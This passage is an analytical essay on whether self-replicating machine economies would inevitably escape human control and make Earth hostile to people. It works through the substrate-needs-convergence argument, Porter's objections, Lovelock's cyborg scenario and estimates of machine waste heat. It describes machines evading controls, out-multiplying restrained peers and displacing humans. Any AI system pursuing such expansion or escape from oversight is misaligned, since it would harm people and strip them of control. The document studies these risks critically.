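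It is hard to dispute that some effects would escape, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that the escaping effects would always eventually be enough to overwhelm the control system. This claim is the fifth of nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024), a summary of the argument, and both supporters and critics in the discussion below the summary call it the crux. Petillo doesn't try to prove it and claims only that the overall argument is plausible. When a reader asked where to find the proof, the reply was that people would first have to understand the shape of the argument. A proof is needed, however, because *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life as impossible in principle.

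Critics reply that errors don't have to accumulate. Selection works only on differences, and engineers can make copying errors very rare. If a computer keeps three copies of a file and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote gets a bit wrong about three times in a trillion. Ellen accepts this for data but doubts that it applies to a whole economy. A correct copy of a file is easy to define, but nobody can list in advance every way a machine that keeps learning might harm its surroundings.

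One supporter cites the door panel that came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, even though two earlier 737 MAX crashes had led to stricter checks. The example shows that harmful errors get past good engineers. But American regulators then grounded 171 of the aircraft and airlines inspected the bolts, so this error didn't spread. This kind of error correction works when the first failure is survivable and somebody who notices it has the power to stop the machines.

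Petillo compares parts that escape control with cancer cells that the immune system fails to suppress. Ellen and other supporters think the problem gets worse as a system grows, because more parts can interact in more ways. But cancer doesn't always become more of a threat as animals get larger. An elephant has dozens of times as many cells as a person but seems less likely to die of cancer, perhaps because it has about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. However, elephants evolved this protection over many generations in which animals without it left fewer young. A single worldwide machine system would not have gone through this selection, and might not get another chance if its controls failed.

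### Mitchell Porter's objections

Mitchell Porter, commenting below Ellen's post, agrees that the physical needs of machines may be a better guide to the distant future than their present goals. But he thinks Landry has found a tendency rather than a logical necessity. Designers might give an AI an aversion to pollution, much as parents teach small children to use a toilet. A civilisation of machines might also leave a useful resource alone for generations, just as most Hindus don't eat beef although India has many cattle. He also suggests that a very intelligent system could add many separate safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once.

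Ellen answers that children depend on their parents and have evolved to learn from them, while self-sufficient machines would not depend on people. He points out that cows need almost the same surroundings as humans, and that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in evolution. He also says that almost every machine would have to show restraint, because the few that didn't would multiply.

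The last reply is the most important. If 99 per cent of machines limited their growth to 2 per cent a year and the rest grew by 5 per cent, the fast-growing ones would become the majority in about 160 years. This assumes the restrained machines do nothing about the others. Most Indian states ban or restrict the slaughter of cows by law rather than relying on individual restraint. The restrained machines could stay a majority if they shut down the fast growers early, but whether they could find all of them in time is again a question about control.

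*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that a barrier between the machine world and the living one would have to be perfect for all time, because a single pinhole would let machines through to multiply. The risk is real, but the conclusion is too strong. A barrier with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 39 per cent chance of failing within Landry's 500 years. Keeping the total below 1 per cent would require an annual chance of about one in 50,000, which is demanding but less than perfection. People can also undo some invasions. For example, conservationists have removed rats brought by ships from hundreds of islands.

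Porter's other suggestion is symbiosis, in which two kinds of organism benefit from living together. Ellen asks what people could offer machines that did all physical and mental work better than people and built their own parts. This is a serious difficulty for people but less of one for other species. Grass, for example, could keep dust off solar panels.

Porter objects that machines could leave the Earth and use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replies that leaving would take more resources than staying, so at least some machines would stay and multiply on Earth.

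### Which side effects would spread?

The argument that machines would make the planet hostile to humans because their needs differ from ours is weaker than the dispute about control suggests. Making silicon requires a furnace, but the furnace is enclosed, so hot weather outside wouldn't help it much. Selection would favour a side effect only if the machines that cause it benefited more than their rivals. If one factory used its resources to dry out the air of a whole continent, every other factory there would get the same dry air without using any. The design that did the drying would therefore spread more slowly than the rest, if it spread at all.

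Land, energy and raw materials are different, because a factory that gets hold of them keeps the benefit. If one design of solar-panel factory used only rooftops and another also leased farmland, the second would get more power and could build more copies. Selection therefore favors machines that expand much more strongly than machines that adjust the Earth's climate to suit themselves. Petillo's argument is about expansion, which makes it easier to defend than Ellen's contrast between furnace heat and room temperature. The danger is much the same as in the bidding for farmland, but it doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

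Expansion can still transform a planet through its waste. More than two billion years ago, microbes that lived on sunlight and water filled the air with oxygen, a by-product that was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Porter mentions this as a precedent for machines displacing the living world. Descendants of the older microbes survive in mud and in the guts of animals, where oxygen barely reaches, much as some people might survive in sealed buildings. Heat is the hardest by-product for machines to avoid.

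### Lovelock's shared limit

Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis in the 1970s, which holds that living things, air, rock and sea together keep conditions on Earth within the range that life can tolerate. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, Lovelock predicted a new age in which machines that designed and built themselves would be far more intelligent than people. He called these machines cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh.

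Lovelock expected cyborgs and people to share an interest in preventing dangerous warming because neither can tolerate temperatures above about 50 °C, Powell reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*. He told BBC Science Focus (*James Lovelock*) that "in their own interests, the cyborgs will be obliged to join us" in keeping the planet cool. In an extract from his book published by Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he adds that the machines will need people and the rest of the living world to regulate the climate, "initially at least".

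50 °C is close to the limit for today's most tolerant air-cooled servers, but designers could raise that limit. The figure makes more sense as a limit for a planet covered in water. Air at 50 °C can hold about seven times as much water vapour as air at 15 °C, and water vapour traps heat, so an ocean that hot would warm the air further. The warming might continue until most of the water had evaporated. Few machines could work outdoors in such conditions.

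However, a shared limit of 50 °C wouldn't protect people. The Earth's average temperature is about 15 °C, so an average of 50 °C would mean 35 degrees of warming. That is about three times the warming that Sherwood and Huber found would at times be deadly where most people now live. If Lovelock meant the hottest afternoons, the limit would be much stricter, since a few places already reach 50 °C. But machines could avoid those places or keep their equipment indoors there.

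Lovelock also wanted a cool sea. The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia’s Fever* describes the clear, warm water off a holiday beach as a "dead zone" and puts the threshold at a surface temperature of 15 °C. Warm surface water floats on the colder water below, which stops nutrients from rising and starves the plankton. This has little to do with the limit for machines. They don't need food from the sea, so warm water would matter to them mainly through its effect on the climate.

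### Cooling the planet without living things

Living things cool the Earth partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. *James Lovelock at 100* reports his claim that without the plants on land and in the sea, the planet would be on its way to becoming as hot as Venus. Living things can also cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Lovelock and Andrew Watson showed how in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model described in the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*.

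Daisyworld is an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow, under a sun that slowly brightens. At first only black daisies are warm enough to grow, because they absorb more light. As they spread, they warm the planet. As the sun gets brighter, the black daisies overheat and white ones replace them, reflecting more light and cooling the planet. The temperature stays close to what suits daisies for a long time, though the daisies do nothing except grow where they can. Eventually the sun becomes too bright even for a planet covered in white daisies, and they all die.

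The white daisies cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and white plastic would do the same. Powell notes that Lovelock himself thought cyborgs might cover large areas with mirrors. A square metre of sunny desert receives about 250 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. A mirror might reflect 90 per cent of this, compared with 35 per cent for sand, and after losses in the air it would send about 100 extra watts back to space. Offsetting a 1 per cent increase in the sunlight that the Earth absorbs means sending back about 1,200 terawatts (a terawatt is a million megawatts), which would take about 12 million square kilometres of mirrors, an area larger than the Sahara.

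The Sun takes roughly 100 million years to brighten by 1 per cent, so mirrors covering an area the size of the Sahara, kept clean and in repair, would offset its brightening for that long. Faster warming would need a faster response, but reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would be far cheaper than mirrors. Machines therefore wouldn't need to keep the planet alive just to control its temperature.

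Machines would still have a reason not to destroy the Earth's forests and soils. If all the carbon in living things and soils entered the air quickly, it would trap about 8.5 more watts per square metre. Cancelling that would take about 43 million square kilometres of mirrors, an area equal to nearly 30 per cent of the world's land. Leaving the forests and soils alone would usually be easier. This is the soundest part of Lovelock's argument, and it applies even if machines have no interest in wildlife.

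Even if machines needed living things to help cool the planet, they would not need people for this. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, Lovelock thought that this need would give cyborgs an incentive to conserve humans. But forests stored carbon long before there were people, and people now add about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air each year.

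Lovelock didn't expect the partnership to last. Powell describes a later stage in which cyborgs, needing neither oxygen nor water, remake the living world to suit themselves. They might replace plants with electronic versions that generate power from sunlight, or with trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. In this scenario, oxygen levels would plummet, the sky would turn brown, and "organic Gaia will probably die", as Lovelock put it. Oxygen would actually fall so slowly that people would starve first. Lovelock was optimistic for intelligence in general rather than for humans, and he imagined that the cyborgs wouldn't grieve for us.

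Lovelock gave no date for the change, but one of his remarks suggests that it might come early. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Discover asked him whether cyborgs could survive the Sun's eventual overheating of the Earth. He answered that they would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, so they might not worry about something so distant. At that speed, a century would feel like a million years. If cyborgs ignored dangers that seemed that far off, they might also ignore warming that took a century, which would greatly weaken his main reason for expecting them to cool the planet.

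### How much heat could machines release?

Machines also warm the Earth directly. Averaged over its whole surface and over day and night, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates about as much back to space. If machines released heat equal to 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, the total would be:

2.4 watts per square metre × 510 million million square metres ≈ 1,200 terawatts

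The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, so this is some 60 times present use.

The planet would warm until it radiated the extra heat away. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, so 3 °C of warming per doubling comes to about 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre. Machine heat of 2.4 watts per square metre should therefore cause roughly 2 °C of warming, on top of any from greenhouse gases. This is approximate because machines release their heat near the ground and in particular places, while carbon dioxide traps heat all over the world.

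At present the effect is small. Twenty terawatts spread over the Earth's surface is 0.04 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by about 0.03 °C. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute reports that direct heat from energy use over the past 25 years has had about the same effect as one year of greenhouse warming, though it can matter more locally during hot weather.

Growth in energy use could change this. Energy use would become 60 times as large in ln(60) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate) years, which is about 140 years at 3 per cent a year and about 16 years at 30 per cent. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites an earlier projection of about 10 °C of warming over 350 years, which on the figures above would take growth of only about 1.7 per cent a year. A world full of machines might therefore be hot, contrary to the popular claim that it would be cold.

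Ending carbon emissions would not solve the problem of waste heat. *Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, Martin and Feulner, 2019) suggests that new carbon-free sources such as fusion could speed up the growth in energy use. But carbon-free sources differ in how much heat they add.

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the Earth. A fission plant typically turns a third of its heat into electricity. The other two-thirds warms the air or water near the plant, and the electricity becomes heat wherever somebody uses it. Each unit of electricity from such a plant therefore adds three units of heat.

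Solar panels mostly absorb energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Farmland typically absorbs about 80 of every 100 units of sunlight that reach it, and a panel absorbs about 93, so the panel adds 13 units of heat. If it turns 20 of the 93 units into electricity, it adds 0.65 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* gives the same reason for solar power's extra heat. Pale desert sand absorbs only about 65 units, so a panel there adds more heat.

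| Source | Heat added per unit of electricity | Electricity that would warm the Earth by about 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and hydroelectric power | Almost none | No limit from heat, but supply is limited |
| Solar panels over farmland | 0.65 | 1,800 terawatts |
| Solar panels over pale desert | 1.4 | 860 terawatts |
| Fusion, at 40 per cent efficiency | 2.5 | 480 terawatts |
| Fission, at 33 per cent efficiency | 3 | 400 terawatts |

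Solar panels covering all 13 billion hectares of ice-free land would yield about 1,300 terawatts, at 100 kilowatts a hectare. A machine economy that ran on solar power would probably take people's farmland long before its heat became deadly. One that ran on fusion or fission would need far less land for power and might not take farmland, but its heat could make that land too hot to farm.

### Would machines stop at a temperature people can bear?

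Machines couldn't go on heating the planet forever. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents an economic model in which heat damages production, and growth lasts only if someone deals with the heat. An automated economy would therefore have its own reason to stop heating the planet once machines lost more than they gained from it, but by then the planet could be far too hot for people.

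Going from 2 °C of waste-heat warming to 10 °C means using five times as much energy. A solar panel loses about 0.4 per cent of its output for each degree it warms, so the extra 8 °C would reduce its output by about 3 per cent. Floods, failed power lines and rivers too warm to cool power stations would cause much larger losses, but the damage would have to destroy four-fifths of everything produced to cancel the fivefold gain. People would have lost much of their farmland and, in many places, could no longer work safely outdoors in summer.

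That calculation applies to a single planner who controls all the machines. Separate operators would have even less reason to stop, because waste heat is an externality. If an operator responsible for 1 per cent of a total of 1,200 terawatts doubled in size, it would warm the world by only 0.02 °C and reduce the output of its own panels by less than 0.01 per cent. Everyone else would bear nearly all the harm. A tax on heat could change the operator's decision, but only if those who set the tax counted the harm to people.

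Energy use might stop growing for other reasons first. In the United States it has barely changed since 2000, although the economy has grown by more than half. Nobody knows whether the demand for computing has a natural limit. More efficient machines would also help, but if energy use would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would delay any given level of heat by less than 80 years.

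Operators could also move the computing that produces the most heat into orbit. Computers there would run on sunlight that would mostly have missed the Earth, and radiate their heat into space. An operator will move when launching and maintaining the equipment costs less than running it on the ground. Heat will affect that decision only as much as it costs the operator, and 10 °C of warming would cost a data centre's owner much less than it would cost a farmer.
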